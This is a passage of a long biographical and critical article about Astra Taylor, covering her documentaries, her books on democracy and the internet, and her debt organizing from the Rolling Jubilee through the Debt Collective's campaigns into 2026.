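# Astra Taylor: filmmaker, writer and Debt Collective organizer

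## Education, philosophy films and work on democracy, 1979–2019

Astra Taylor (born September 30, 1979, in Winnipeg) is a Canadian-American documentary filmmaker, writer and political organizer. She grew up mostly in Athens, Georgia, and lives in New York City. She has directed three feature documentaries about philosophy and has written or edited eight books, on subjects including the internet, democracy, economic insecurity and the far right. She took part in Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, and co-founded the Debt Collective, a union for debtors. Her Penguin Random House author page also lists an American Book Award for *The People's Platform* and the 2023 CBC Massey Lectures, a Canadian public lecture series.

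Catalogues disagree about two of her books, dating *Remake the World* to 2020 or 2021 and *Solidarity* to 2024 or 2025.

| Year | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | *Zizek!* | Documentary |
| 2008 | *Examined Life* | Documentary |
| 2009 | *Examined Life: Excursions with Contemporary Thinkers* | Companion book of interviews (editor) |
| 2012 | *Occupy!: Scenes from Occupied America* | Anthology (co-editor) |
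| 2014 | *The People's Platform* | Book on culture and power online |
| 2018 | *What Is Democracy?* | Documentary |
| 2019 | *Democracy May Not Exist, but We'll Miss It When It's Gone* | Book |
| 2020 or 2021 | *Remake the World* | Essays |
| 2023 | *The Age of Insecurity* | Massey Lectures |
| 2024 or 2025 | *Solidarity* | Book, with Leah Hunt-Hendrix |
| 2026 | *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World* | Book, with Naomi Klein |

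### Unschooling

In *The Democratic Education of Unschoolers*, an essay first published in the magazine *n+1*, Taylor (2013) describes why she left school in Tucson, Arizona. Her teacher wanted to move her up a year in math, but the principal refused because every later teacher would then have to accommodate her, and she stopped going. Her mother, who had spent part of her teens at an experimental boarding school in the Yukon, tried for a few weeks to teach from lesson plans, but Taylor wouldn't follow them. The family then turned to unschooling, which is education at home led by the child's interests, without a set curriculum. Taylor and her three younger siblings had no textbooks, tests or timetable. For three years she published a newsletter on animal rights and the environment, which she thinks prepared her for her adult work better than almost anything else she has done.

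At 13 she chose to enroll in ninth grade because she worried about the opportunities she might lose without a diploma. She admits that she took some pleasure in handing over responsibility, since she received daily praise at school, though it was for diligence and not for thinking. At 16 she left to take classes at the University of Georgia, and a year later she went to Brown University, where administrators told the freshmen that they were the most capable people of their generation. She didn't believe it. When she told a friend back home that she planned to get a degree in physics, he asked why, since she didn't do physics outside class. She dropped out at the end of the year.

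Accounts of Taylor's graduate education differ. *Astra Taylor, Examined Life*, a 2009 interview in Filmmaker, credits her in its introduction with a master's degree in sociology, philosophy and cultural theory from the New School in New York. Other accounts call it a master's in liberal studies. In the interview itself, Taylor says she dropped out of graduate school in 2001, at 21. She may have finished the master's and left before going further.

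Taylor takes from this a lesson about authority more than teaching technique. The adults at home never lorded the right answers over the children, so failure felt honorable, and her parents relied on curiosity where schools rely on coercion. She thinks the argument over compulsory schooling comes down to whether we trust people to be curious. But she doesn't present unschooling as ideal. It was the better of the two extremes available in Georgia. She wanted, and says she still wants, an intellectual community, which she never quite found at home or at school.

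A former student teacher answered the essay in Jacobin's *The Case for Cinderblocks* (2012). Uneasy about being an authority figure, this teacher had refused to call on anyone whose hand wasn't up. As a result, outgoing students got many chances to speak and uninterested ones were ignored. This is a serious problem for Taylor's view, because when a teacher gives up authority, confident students take it instead of everyone sharing it equally. Taylor's evidence comes from one household with a father on a university faculty, so it can't show what would happen to children with less at home to be curious about. She does grant that schools probably both reduce social differences and reinforce them.

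### *Zizek!* (2005)

Taylor left graduate school wanting more hands-on work. She co-directed a 45-minute film about infant malnutrition in Senegal and then worked as associate producer on *Persons of Interest* (2004), about the treatment of Arabs and Muslims in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Her job was mostly to persuade people in precarious positions to appear on screen. The work convinced her that documentaries are nearly futile as a direct step towards social change. She told *Filmmaker* that this conclusion freed her to make films for their own sake and to mix them with philosophy.

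Taylor started *Zizek!* in 2003, at about 23. She told Hogeveen in *What Is Democracy?*, a 2019 interview for the journal *Another Gaze*, that making it was essentially her film school. The film is about Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher who reads politics and popular culture through Jacques Lacan's psychoanalytic theory. The 71-minute film follows him from New York lecture halls to Buenos Aires and his home in Ljubljana, according to Kino Lorber's *Zizek!*. PopMatters' *Zizek! (2005)* describes Taylor as pointing the camera at him and getting out of the way, breaking up the scenes with samples of his prose.

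The film keeps returning to Žižek's fame, which he distrusts. He says that making him popular is a way of resisting taking him seriously. According to The A.V. Club's review, his admirers also frighten him, since he suspects that they are looking to him for instructions. Critics disagreed about whether Taylor had examined his celebrity or added to it. A. O. Scott of *The New York Times* thought she was too thrilled by her hero to get any analytical distance from him. PopMatters gave the film eight out of ten but noted that the finished cut favored his wilder outbursts and left harder philosophy in the deleted scenes. Taylor's next film drew a similar but stronger complaint.

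### *Examined Life* (2008)

Taylor pitched the film as "philosophers on walks" at Hot Docs, the Toronto documentary festival, where commissioning editors from one country after another told her that nobody at home would want to see it. She later said that her producers had at first believed in the film more than she did. The terms she offered participants were ten minutes each, no jargon, and no cutting between speakers, so that each would have what she called a coherent universe.

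Eight thinkers accepted. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* Taylor had read at 12, stands among the boutiques of Fifth Avenue and asks why someone who would ruin expensive shoes to save a drowning child would buy them at all, when the money could go to Oxfam. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in a Toronto airport, points out that we may see more people in an hour than our distant ancestors saw in their lives, and asks how that affects a morality that evolved in small groups. Žižek picks through a London garbage dump and attacks the idea that nature would be stable and benign without us. The other segments feature Avital Ronell, Martha Nussbaum, Michael Hardt, Judith Butler and Cornel West. West returns three times, talking from the back seat while Taylor drives him around Manhattan.

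In another segment, Butler, best known for work on gender, walks through San Francisco's Mission District with Astra Taylor's sister Sunaura, a painter and disability activist who uses a wheelchair. Butler told Mana that the two had not met before, although they look like old friends in the film. Astra Taylor paired them because she thought they would have things to say to each other.

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Examined Life Transcript* gives the whole exchange. Butler asks what it means for the two of them to take a walk. Sunaura Taylor says she goes for a walk almost every day and uses that word for it. She moved to San Francisco because its curb cuts and accessible transport bring disabled people out in public, which gets everyone else used to them. Butler says nobody walks without some technique and some support from outside the body, so the idea that able-bodied people are self-sufficient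 may be false. Sunaura Taylor then separates impairment, which is her fused joints and weaker muscles, from disability, which society adds through poor housing options, closed careers and isolation. She could carry a coffee cup to her table in her mouth, but other people's discomfort makes that harder than asking for help. When she lived in Brooklyn, she would sit in a park for hours working up the nerve to order a coffee alone.

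Then she gets cold, and they go into a secondhand clothes shop, where Butler helps her into a red sweater. At the till she asks the cashier for the bills first and the coins after, because she can't hold both at once. This ordinary exchange makes a good part of the argument, since the audience sees her ask for help and get it without fuss. Outside, Butler recalls a young man in Maine with a swishing, feminine walk whose classmates attacked him and threw him off a bridge to his death. On this account, the way someone moves is one of the things people use to decide whether that person counts as human.

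Butler ends by returning to the coffee. To ask for help with a cup is to ask whether we live in a world where people assist each other, and whether basic needs are a social matter or each person's private problem. Butler claims both that everybody depends on others, which the shoe and the curb cuts support well, and that we should organize politics around that fact. The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, because people can depend on each other through markets, families or servants and still leave plenty of needs unmet. Butler seems aware of the gap, and says only that "hopefully" others will take up this recognition. Taylor raised the same theme while promoting the film during the financial crisis, when she asked in MPR News' *Astra Taylor takes philosophy to the streets* (2009) why her society was so obsessed with the self-made individual.

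### Nussbaum's objection

The sharpest criticism of *Examined Life* came from Martha Nussbaum, who appears in it. In "Inheriting Socrates," published in The Point in January 2010, she called Taylor gifted and sincere but said her film betrayed the Socratic tradition. She considered only Singer, Appiah and herself philosophers in the usual sense, and thought most of the others cared too little for rigorous argument. Her main objection was to the film's form. Socrates questioned people as an equal and took nothing on authority, whereas Taylor's philosophers walk alone and make pronouncements. Nussbaum said that the filming had been a real exchange, in which Taylor questioned her intelligently and she raised objections to her own views, but that the edit cut this out. Viewers therefore heard what she called a guru stating positions without the arguments for them.

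Taylor's account of the editing supports Nussbaum's factual claims. Taylor had told *Filmmaker* a year earlier that every segment was a conversation, that she cut her own voice as much as she could, and that the pace left less room for digression than she had expected. She wanted the gap to let viewers insert themselves into the walk. Some viewers may do that, but they can't supply the objections Nussbaum raised to her own arguments, which the film left out. Shortage of time wasn't the whole problem, either. Nussbaum's counterexample, *The Chicago Sessions*, cut six hours of footage to one and, by her account, still kept the back-and-forth between twelve students and pairs or trios of professors chosen because they disagreed.

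Nussbaum overstates her case when she says that the philosopher is always alone, since Butler appears with Sunaura Taylor. In the 2013 essay *Bubble*, the philosopher Anat Biletzki calls Butler's segment a dialogue, in which Sunaura Taylor may even get more screen time, and all the others lectures of a kind. *Examined Life*, another essay in The Point, which published Nussbaum's, also regretted that the film kept its thinkers apart, but made an exception of Butler, who seemed open to the conversation and to the street. It recalled that Nussbaum had publicly attacked Butler's work a decade earlier. Nussbaum's essay does not discuss the Butler scene.

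Taylor comes closest to an answer in the 2019 interview, where Hogeveen asked, without mentioning Nussbaum, why she doesn't film philosophers talking to each other. Taylor said that thinking on a walk had struck her as a private act, that she was tired of watching people argue online, and that staged debates force a choice between two sides when there are usually more. One example of what she wanted to avoid was a banker facing off against a poor person. She added that she had never accepted the school of political theory that treats rational debate as the key to democracy. This explains her taste, but it responds to a cruder proposal than Nussbaum's, which was for joint inquiry in which people find out exactly where they differ.

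### *What Is Democracy?* (2018)

In 2009 Taylor had no plans for another strictly philosophical film. She wrote *The People's Platform* and spent several years organizing. In a director's statement for the National Film Board of Canada's *What Is Democracy?*, she writes that the organizing led her to return to philosophical filmmaking. The crowds of 2011 had demanded "real democracy," and she wanted to know what the word meant.

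The new film has about 35 speakers, and this time Taylor appears on screen, asking questions. The speakers include theorists such as Wendy Brown, Angela Davis and West, as well as trauma surgeons, asylum seekers, factory workers and former prime ministers. The film moves between Greece and the United States and returns throughout to Plato's *Republic* and its warning about cities split between rich and poor. It also has a recurring conversation with the socialist-feminist scholar Silvia Federici, filmed in front of *The Allegory of Good and Bad Government*, a fourteenth-century fresco in Siena, one of the towns where modern banking began.

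Some of the best material comes from people with no theory to defend. In The Intercept's *From Athens to North Carolina, Filmmaker Astra Taylor Asks* (2019), the reviewer singles out a Miami barber who talks about his nine years in prison while giving a customer a shave and haircut. A group of Miami schoolchildren look blank when Taylor asks about democracy, but become fluent and indignant when they discuss how their school rations hot lunches. Hancox (2018) reports in the art magazine *Frieze* that an Afghan refugee in Athens says democracy is justice, and distrusts talk of freedom because the powerful can use their freedom against other people.

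The film's central puzzle, which Brown takes from Rousseau, is that only people with democratic habits can build a democracy, yet they acquire those habits only by living in one. (Her first explanation was so academic that Taylor burst out laughing, and they tried again in plainer words.) According to The Intercept, the film all but dissolved the paradox, since nearly everyone Taylor meets shows civic feeling but lacks institutions. I doubt a film could show that. Taylor chose these people, questioned them patiently, and by her own account built the film so that audiences would find schoolgirls and refugees profound. Rousseau also had in mind the experience of governing together and living with the results, which talking thoughtfully to a sympathetic interviewer doesn't provide.

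Critics mostly liked the film, with 96 percent of 26 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes favorable. However, *The Hollywood Reporter* found it scattered, and *The New York Times* suggested that a tighter film might have focused more on either philosophy or reporting.

### Democracy as a set of tensions

The companion book, *Democracy May Not Exist, but We'll Miss It When It's Gone*, came out in May 2019. In it, Taylor starts from the literal Greek meaning of democracy, that the people rule, and argues that who they are and how they rule will always be open to dispute. Each of the eight chapters covers a pair of goods or demands that are in tension. Taylor lists the pairs in *The Tensions in Democracy*, an interview on the LPE Project's blog about law and political economy: equality and freedom, consensus and conflict, coercion and choice, exclusion and inclusion, structure and spontaneity, public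 opinion and expert knowledge, global and local scale, and the future and the present.

She thinks none of these will ever go away. In this she differs from Marx, to whom she otherwise owes a great deal, because he expected the contradictions of capitalism to resolve under communism. Taylor can imagine a society without the present class divisions, but she expects its people to go on arguing about better problems, such as how much to plan from the top or how to reconcile workers' control of a firm with solidarity across borders. Nor can either half of a pair fully displace the other. Publishers Weekly's *Democracy May Not Exist, but We’ll Miss It When It’s Gone* gives the example of a group that decides everything by consensus. With no way to force a quick decision, the group deadlocks and falls apart, so even the freest choice needs some coercion behind it.

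The chapter on inclusion and exclusion, which Taylor says was the hardest to write, illustrates her method. If the people rule, somebody has to decide who the people are, and they can't do it by vote, because a vote already requires a list of voters. Taylor is doubtful about including everyone, because she finds it hard to picture a decision-making body of eight billion that wouldn't be either incoherent or imperial, and she thinks particular communities should have a say over what affects them. That means there will be boundaries, but the existing ones came largely out of racism and conquest, and she also holds to an ideal of human solidarity that extends across all boundaries.

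Taylor wants to make exclusion from a community less harmful by greatly reducing inequality between and within countries. Today exclusion exposes people to domination and exploitation, and for some it amounts to a death sentence. In the meantime, she points to Canada's private sponsorship program, under which small groups of citizens support refugees, and suggests that Americans push for something similar. She doesn't trust judges to make communities more inclusive, since nineteenth-century American courts defended segregation against citizens who already opposed it.

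I find this persuasive about the harm but much less so about the boundary. Making exclusion easier to bear doesn't settle where the boundary should be, and a sponsorship program lets citizens include a few more people without giving those outside any say.

Taylor's book has a political direction, though it doesn't set out a list of steps. She wants the sponsorship scheme, and she attacks the power that the Supreme Court, the Electoral College and the Senate give to a wealthy and disproportionately white minority. Debets (2020), in *Democracy, with all its Shortcomings, is Still Worth Defending*, reads the entire book as a case that late capitalism and self-rule are incompatible. Taylor partly invites the objection that she offers no programme. In her director's statement, she disclaims any "ten-point plan." Talking to Hogeveen, she compared her book with Jordan Peterson's *12 Rules for Life*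 and Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, and said that hers is full of paradoxes because there is no easy answer.

The objection is stronger against the method. Suppose a city has to decide whether residents who aren't citizens may vote for mayor. Recognizing that inclusion and exclusion both have a claim, and that the question will come up again, doesn't favor either answer. Taylor might lean towards one because she believes exclusion does the most damage where people are unequal. That belief doesn't come from the tension itself, so someone could accept all eight pairs and still vote against her on nearly everything.

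She could reply that equality was part of the definition from the start. She likes Aristotle's description of democracy as rule by the poor, who always outnumber the rich. But a reader who takes the word to mean majority rule has no reason to agree, and majority rule has its own problems. Jacobin's *Democracy Is a Puzzle* (2019) describes a hypothetical referendum that overwhelmingly backs an outcome the reviewer hates to call democratic but can't quite deny is democratic. By the time the book appeared, she had spent five years making more specific demands through the Debt Collective.

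## From Occupy Wall Street to a debtors' union, 2011–2026

Taylor came to the issue of debt through Occupy Wall Street. On September 17, 2011, protesters camped in Zuccotti Park, near the New York Stock Exchange, and called themselves the 99 percent, as opposed to the richest 1 percent. They ran the camp through open assemblies and never agreed on a list of demands. Similar camps appeared in other cities, and police cleared the New York one after two months. Taylor joined the protest and, with Keith Gessen, a founder of *n+1*, Sarah Leonard and several others, edited the *Occupy!* gazette, a newspaper of reports and arguments from the movement. The gazette contributed material to the anthology of the same name.

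### Debt as a shared condition

Once the camps had gone, the movement needed another way to hold people together. According to Guernica, Strike Debt came from a merger of two Occupy groups, the Occupy Student Debt Campaign and Occupy Theory. *Strike Debt and the Rolling Jubilee* (Graeff, 2016) dates its work from May 2012. Student loans in the United States had just passed $1 trillion, students in Québec were on strike, and New York activists called a debtors' assembly. In the Debt Collective's *Can’t Pay Won’t Pay* (2020), Taylor and her four co-authors recall that people testified for more than two hours about ambulance bills, lost jobs and loans taken out to help relatives. Many said they had never talked about these things in public.

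The five authors argue that most people borrow because wages and public services don't cover the basics, and that few have simply overspent. In their view, a patient and a student with different lenders have the same problem, because each had to borrow for something the public should pay for. They add that the word "solidarity" comes from a Roman legal term for a debt that several people held in common, so that if one couldn't pay, the others had to. They also recognize that debt hurts some people more than others. Citing a 2016 study, they say that Black graduates leave college owing about $7,400 more than white graduates, and that four years later the gap is $25,000.

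A common cause doesn't give debtors a common opponent, though. Unlike factory workers, who have the same boss and see each other every day, debtors have thousands of different lenders and rarely meet. The authors admit that many don't know who profits from their payments. Occupy activists had already tried and failed to get a million student borrowers to default together.

Strike Debt's first publication, *The Debt Resistors' Operations Manual*, had the same problem. The Awl's *Assets & Liabilities*, whose writer supported the group and gave it money, criticized the manual for wavering between encouraging political default and giving standard advice about credit reports. The manual also made bankruptcy sound nearly hopeless for student borrowers, although a 2008 study had found that 57 percent of bankrupt borrowers who went to court to prove "undue hardship" won at least a partial discharge.

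### The Rolling Jubilee

Strike Debt's best-known project, the Rolling Jubilee, bought people's unpaid debts to cancel them. If a patient can't pay a $1,000 emergency room bill, the hospital may eventually write it off as a loss and sell it, in a bundle with many others, to a debt collector for only $50. The patient still owes $1,000, and the collector profits from anything it collects above $50. As a volunteer explains in Truthout's *The Joys of Abolishing Debt*, the Rolling Jubilee used donations to buy such bundles, then cancelled the debts and posted each person a letter with the news.

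The project launched in November 2012 with a four-hour telethon. The main draw was the reclusive musician Jeff Mangum, who was married to Taylor. By the spring of 2015 the project had abolished nearly $32 million of debt for 16,000 people, according to its own totals in Business Insider's *Occupy Wall Street's plan to beat consumer debt*. Truthout puts the money raised at $701,317. If all of that was spent on buying debt, the debt cost about 2.2 cents on the dollar. The average recipient shed about $2,000 of debt, at a cost to donors of about $44.

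Those figures overstate the gain. Old debt sells cheaply because collectors expect to recover very little of it, so many recipients would never have paid the $2,000 anyway. Recipients mostly gained an end to harassment, because whoever buys the debt can still phone, sue or go after wages. The Awl's writer was therefore wrong to say that the original lenders had in effect already forgiven these debts. Mike Konczal, an economics writer whom The Awl interviewed, more accurately called the debt functionally worthless but said it had "harassment value."

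### The charity objection

The television host Chris Hayes asked Taylor whether she was just running a charity, and whether she could even find the people whose debts she was forgiving. She replied that the cancellations would have concrete effects, but that the public education was equally important and more radical. She didn't say how the project would find the debtors.

Doug Henwood, a left-wing economics journalist, had a deeper objection to the project and strongly doubted it would take off. In Jacobin's *The Problem with (Strike) Debt* (2012), he welcomed the attention to debt but had serious reservations about the project. He then argued in LBO News' *Rolling Jubilee* (2012) that people fall into debt largely because they lack decent wages, public health care and free college, which only the state could provide, and he did not think a "debt system" was the reason they lacked them.

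Organizers answered Henwood by name in The Nation's *Rolling Jubilee Is a Spark—Not the Solution*. They wrote that they had never meant the Jubilee to solve the debt crisis, and that even mass cancellation would achieve little without a much deeper change to the economy. This concedes most of Henwood's criticism. The case for the project then depends on its value as education and as a way into politics, for which the organizers cited tens of thousands of grateful messages. However, the first letters to debtors hadn't yet arrived, so the messages are better evidence of how supporters felt than of what cancellation did for anyone.

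### A test of medical debt relief

Four economists ran a much better test, reported in *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024). They worked with RIP Medical Debt, a charity that buys and cancels debt on a far larger scale than Strike Debt did. Between 2018 and 2020, their two randomized experiments cancelled medical debt with a total face value of $169 million for 83,401 people.

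| | Hospital experiment | Collector experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Age of debt | About a year after treatment | Several years in collection |
| Price per dollar of debt | 5.5 cents | Less than 1 cent |
| People who got relief | 14,377 | 69,024 |
| Comparison group | 61,496 | 68,014 |
| Average debt cancelled | $1,321 | $2,167 |

The people whose debt the charity bought were chosen at random, so differences between the groups should be due to the relief. The researchers followed everyone's credit reports and surveyed 2,888 people from the hospital experiment.

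They found almost no benefit. People in the hospital comparison group had an average of 1.20 accounts past due, and the results rule out relief reducing that by more than 0.04. Where the collector would otherwise have reported the debt to credit bureaus, credit scores rose by only 3.4 points on average, or 13.8 for people with no other debt in collections. Credit limits in that group rose by $340. Depression was slightly more common among people who got relief, though the difference could have been chance. The experts Kluender and colleagues polled beforehand had expected depression to improve by 7 percentage points, but the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.6.

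Relief also made people less likely to pay their other medical bills. The share with another unpaid bill sent to collections rose 1.1 percentage points, from 16.2 percent. The researchers suggest that some recipients may have expected more relief or misunderstood how much of their debt had been erased. A debtors' union might not object to people refusing to pay hospitals, but these people did so individually, and more of them faced collectors as a result.

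The Rolling Jubilee's average price falls between the prices in the two experiments, so its medical purchases were probably similar to those in the experiments. This makes it hard to keep calling such relief a "lifeline," as its organizers did in The Nation. The result doesn't apply to all debt relief. Kluender and colleagues think that help closer to the time of treatment is more promising, and they cite research finding that student loan forgiveness substantially improved people's finances and earnings. They also didn't measure whether the project changed how people understood debt or drew any of them into a movement, which was what Taylor cared about most.

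### From buying debt to refusing it

The organizers had their own doubts well before the experiments. In 2014 the volunteer who had explained the method in Truthout wrote that the Rolling Jubilee was winding down, partly because it couldn't buy and abolish everyone's debt. Hannah Appel, a co-founder of the Debt Collective, told Common Dreams in 2022, "We cannot crowdsource away everybody's debt." At the Jubilee's prices, a trillion dollars of student loans would have cost $22 billion, and most of those loans weren't for sale, because the federal government held them.

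Taylor's essay collection *Remake the World* helps explain the change of tactics by distinguishing activism from organizing. Anyone can be an activist, even alone, by speaking up for a cause. Organizing is slower and often tedious. It means building lasting institutions, finding an opponent's weaknesses, and persuading isolated people that they are on the same side. By that standard, the Rolling Jubilee was mostly activism, because donors took the action and the people in debt only had to open a letter.

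In September 2014 the project announced its first purchase of student debt and launched the Debt Collective on the same day. The Rolling Jubilee (2014) reported that 2,761 people had owed a total of $3,856,866.11, and Gizmodo reported that the debt was bought for $106,709.48. This time Strike Debt had chosen debtors who all attended Everest College, part of the for-profit chain Corinthian Colleges. The group said it picked the school to draw attention to for-profit education. Other former students owed the federal government money for the same bad courses, which gave them a common opponent that most debtors lack.

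### The Corinthian strike

*Can't Pay Won't Pay* explains a debtors' union with a saying often attributed to the oil tycoon J. Paul Getty: if you owe the bank $100,000, the bank owns you, but if you owe it $100 million, you own the bank. A single borrower who stops paying ruins their credit score and may lose part of their paycheck. If enough borrowers stop together, the lender may find it cheaper to negotiate.

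The Corinthian strike didn't really work like that. In February 2015, 15 former Corinthian students announced that they would not repay their federal loans. On the same day, the Rolling Jubilee said it had abolished another $13 million of private debt for 9,438 of the chain's former students (Common Dreams, 2015). The strike later grew to hundreds of people and then, by the Debt Collective's account, thousands. Even so, the federal government could easily have afforded to ignore them, because it held more than $1 trillion in student loans and could seize wages and tax refunds without going to court.

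The strikers had legal and political leverage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was already suing Corinthian over what it called a predatory lending scheme. Among other things, it accused the chain of paying companies to hire graduates temporarily to improve its job placement figures. The strike made it embarrassing that one federal agency was accusing the school of cheating its students while another, the Department of Education, was collecting on the loans they had taken out to attend.

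The legal part relied on "borrower defense," also known as defense to repayment, a federal rule from the 1990s that let borrowers ask the department to cancel a federal loan if their school had misled them in ways that broke state law. Hardly anyone had used it until the Debt Collective created an online form for these claims. UCLA Luskin's *The Debt Collective*, which is written from the organizers' side, reports that by spring 2017 borrowers had filed 82,000 claims with the form and $600 million in debt had been discharged. By 2020 the total discharged was over $1 billion.

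In June 2022, the department cancelled all remaining federal loans for Corinthian's former students, whether or not they had applied. This covered about 560,000 people and $5.8 billion, an average of a little over $10,000 each.

### Who won it

Ann Bowers, one of the strikers, wrote in In These Times that debtors won through organizing and owed nothing to the Biden administration's good will. After seven years she had reason to think so, but other people did a lot of the work. California's attorney general sued Corinthian in 2013, before the Debt Collective existed, and won a judgment of more than $1.1 billion in 2016. Legal aid lawyers sued the Education Department under Betsy DeVos, Donald Trump's education secretary, who had approved some claims with what she called "extreme displeasure." In 2019 a federal judge held her in contempt because the department had kept collecting from former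 Corinthian students after the court told it to stop. Biden's officials made the final decision, and they could have made borrowers keep applying one by one.

The Debt Collective's particular contribution was to target the government as well as the school. Corinthian went bankrupt in 2015, so a judgment against it was worth little to the students, but the Education Department could cancel their loans. The group also produced too many claims for the department to treat as isolated complaints. It is impossible to know whether the lawyers would have won discharges without a strike. *Can't Pay Won't Pay* overstates the strike's effect when it says that it made discharges possible "for the first time" for defrauded borrowers, because a page earlier it says the campaign used a little-known right that already existed.

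Taylor's part is also easy to exaggerate, since she is the best-known founder. Creative Time's *The Debt Collective* (2015) lists her and Laura Hanna as co-founders, and the two were also the press contacts for the 2014 launch. Taylor, Hanna, Appel, Thomas Gokey and Ann Larson wrote *Can’t Pay Won’t Pay*. In *Dangerous Idea*, a radio piece, Taylor calls herself "one of the instigators" of the Rolling Jubilee, and she has often explained the work to the public. But Larson and Gokey often did that too, and it was the strikers who put their credit and wages at risk.

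### Cancelling everyone's student debt

Corinthian had cheated its students, which gave them a claim that most borrowers don't have. The Debt Collective wanted to cancel all student debt, including loans for good degrees. Its main argument is that education is a public good, so nobody should have had to borrow for it. It also argues that cancellation would help the economy. A member's 2019 article in Common Dreams, *Canceling All College Debt Will Make Us Smarter and Richer*, cites an estimate by the Levy Institute, an economics research center, that full cancellation would add roughly $100 billion a year to the American economy.

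The usual objection to cancelling student debt is that it would favor the better-off. College graduates earn more than people who never went to college, and the largest balances often belong to future doctors and lawyers. The economists Sylvain Catherine and Constantine Yannelis estimated in 2020 that full cancellation would give the top tenth of earners as much as the bottom three tenths combined. Part of the reason is that many low earners would never repay their whole balance, so cancellation is worth less to them than the amount cancelled. The Rolling Jubilee's value was limited for the same reason, because the people whose debts it cancelled were unlikely to have repaid them in full.

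The Debt Collective replies that debt weighs most on people with little family wealth. Black women have the highest student debt burdens, and more than a million borrowers default every year. This shows that many borrowers are in trouble, but not that the money should also go to surgeons. A stronger reply is that programs with conditions tend to miss the people they are meant to help. When *Can't Pay Won't Pay* appeared, the government had rejected more than 99 percent of applicants to a program that promised to forgive the loans of public service workers. Likewise, the automatic discharge for Corinthian borrowers in 2022 reached far more people than years of individual claims had. That is a good argument against complicated applications. The government could still cap the amount per person, which would answer much of the objection without requiring borrowers to prove anything.

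Politicians had moved much closer to the Debt Collective's position by then. Bernie Sanders invited its strikers to the launch of his 2019 bill to cancel all student debt, and a former adviser to Elizabeth Warren credited the group with showing that some debt must be cancelled. In a podcast with Wiener (2021), Taylor described the campaign to make Biden act without Congress. In August 2022 Biden announced income-limited relief of up to $10,000 for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received federal grants for low-income students. The Forge, a magazine for organizers, gives Strike Debt and the Debt Collective much of the credit for this change in the debate. The Supreme Court struck down the plan in June 2023, before it had cancelled any debt.

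### The Debt Collective since 2023

The group did not entirely stop buying debt. In October 2023 its sister organization, the Rolling Jubilee Fund, paid Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta, $125,000 for $9.7 million in unpaid student balances and cancelled them (Morehouse College, 2023). In late 2026 the Debt Collective was also helping California tenants fight evictions and back rent, and campaigning against medical debt and debts from the criminal justice system. The group says on its home page that its movement has abolished more than $100 billion of debt. The Rolling Jubilee's first $32 million and the Morehouse purchase together make up less than 0.05 percent of that, so nearly all of the total must be debt that governments cancelled, for which the group shares credit with many others.

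Meanwhile, federal policy has become harsher for borrowers. Courts blocked SAVE, Biden's income-based repayment plan, in 2024, and the Trump administration has since ended it, leaving 7 million people to find another plan. Collier (2026), in *Trump’s Dismantling of Student Loan Aid Is Crashing Down on Debtors*, interviewed one of them, Jacqueline Wheelock, who had never paid more than $110 a month under SAVE. Her cheapest alternative costs $285 a month, and to keep working toward public service forgiveness she would have to pay at least $693.

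Americans now owe about $1.66 trillion in student loans. In November 2026 a petition asking Trump to pause payments and interest on federal loans passed 200,000 signatures, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Over 200,000 Debtors and Their Allies Demand Student Loan Repayment Pause*. The Student Debt Crisis Center, a separate advocacy group, runs the petition, though the Debt Collective is also demanding a pause. The petition's backers are pressing the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, to support a pause, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

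## Writing on the internet, automation and hidden labor, 2014–2018

*The People's Platform* came out in April 2014, five months before the Debt Collective launched. It is about culture on the internet, especially who gets paid for it. Taylor had stopped believing that putting everyone online would make culture more equal, though she was not nostalgic for the old media.

Her doubts began at a 2009 conference on Web 2.0, the blogs, video sites and social networks that ran on what their users posted. She recalled in *Astra Taylor on The People's Platform* (Harper's, 2014) that people there criticized Hollywood, newspapers and the record industry but cheered for Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. She couldn't see why the new companies, which also had shareholders to please, would behave any better in the long run. She told Kirkus Reviews that the technology conferences she went to had no culture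 makers or activists.

### Why an open internet stayed unequal

Anyone can publish online, but people don't have any more hours to read and watch. *Culture After Google*, Emilie Bickerton's review of the book for *New Left Review*, repeats one of Taylor's figures for how unevenly attention is divided: the top 1 percent of Netflix's inventory accounted for 30 percent of its film rentals. Many sites earn their money from advertising, which rewards clicks, so the money also goes to whatever is already popular. The companies that own the biggest sites keep much of it, and the people who make the songs, films and articles get little. One songwriter told Taylor that it took 47,680 plays on Spotify to earn the royalties from selling one album.

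The old media companies paid for some work that few people wanted, though Taylor doesn't claim they were fair. The newspaper ads that reached sports fans and crossword solvers also paid for foreign correspondents, whose pages were often the least read. Online, readers go straight to the article they want, and that subsidy disappears. Taylor quotes a writer for a news aggregator who had made about 1,107 times more money linking to thin stories about the actress Lindsay Lohan than reporting any original news.

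When the *Baltimore Examiner* closed in 2009, journalists started Investigative Voice, a website that serialized revelations about the government and police and asked readers to contribute. It had the cheap distribution and audience participation that internet enthusiasts had promised. After barely a year the reporters were broke, and the one Taylor knew took a job with a local Fox station so he could see a doctor.

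Taylor also borrows the phrase "tyranny of structurelessness" from the feminist Jo Freeman, who used it around 1970 for groups without official leaders. Such groups have leaders anyway, and members find them hard to challenge because nobody admits that they are in charge. Taylor thinks technology companies get the same protection when they say that they merely run a platform.

A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so one network tends to dominate. The American Prospect credits Taylor with spotting this bias toward monopoly more than a decade ago. Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist who interviewed her in May 2014 for Eurozine's *Beyond digital discontent*, thinks the winner-takes-all pattern is built into the network protocols and isn't just a product of free-market policy. If he is right, a publicly owned Facebook would also crowd out its rivals, and a few people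 would still get most of the attention on it. Public ownership could change who gets the money, which is a large part of what Taylor wants, but it wouldn't by itself give less popular work an audience.

### A filmmaker in the copyright wars

After spending two years making *Examined Life*, Taylor found that strangers had posted it online before it opened in theaters. According to Bickerton, she wrote to ask them to wait a few months so that she could earn back its cost. They swore at her and told her that philosophy belonged to everyone.

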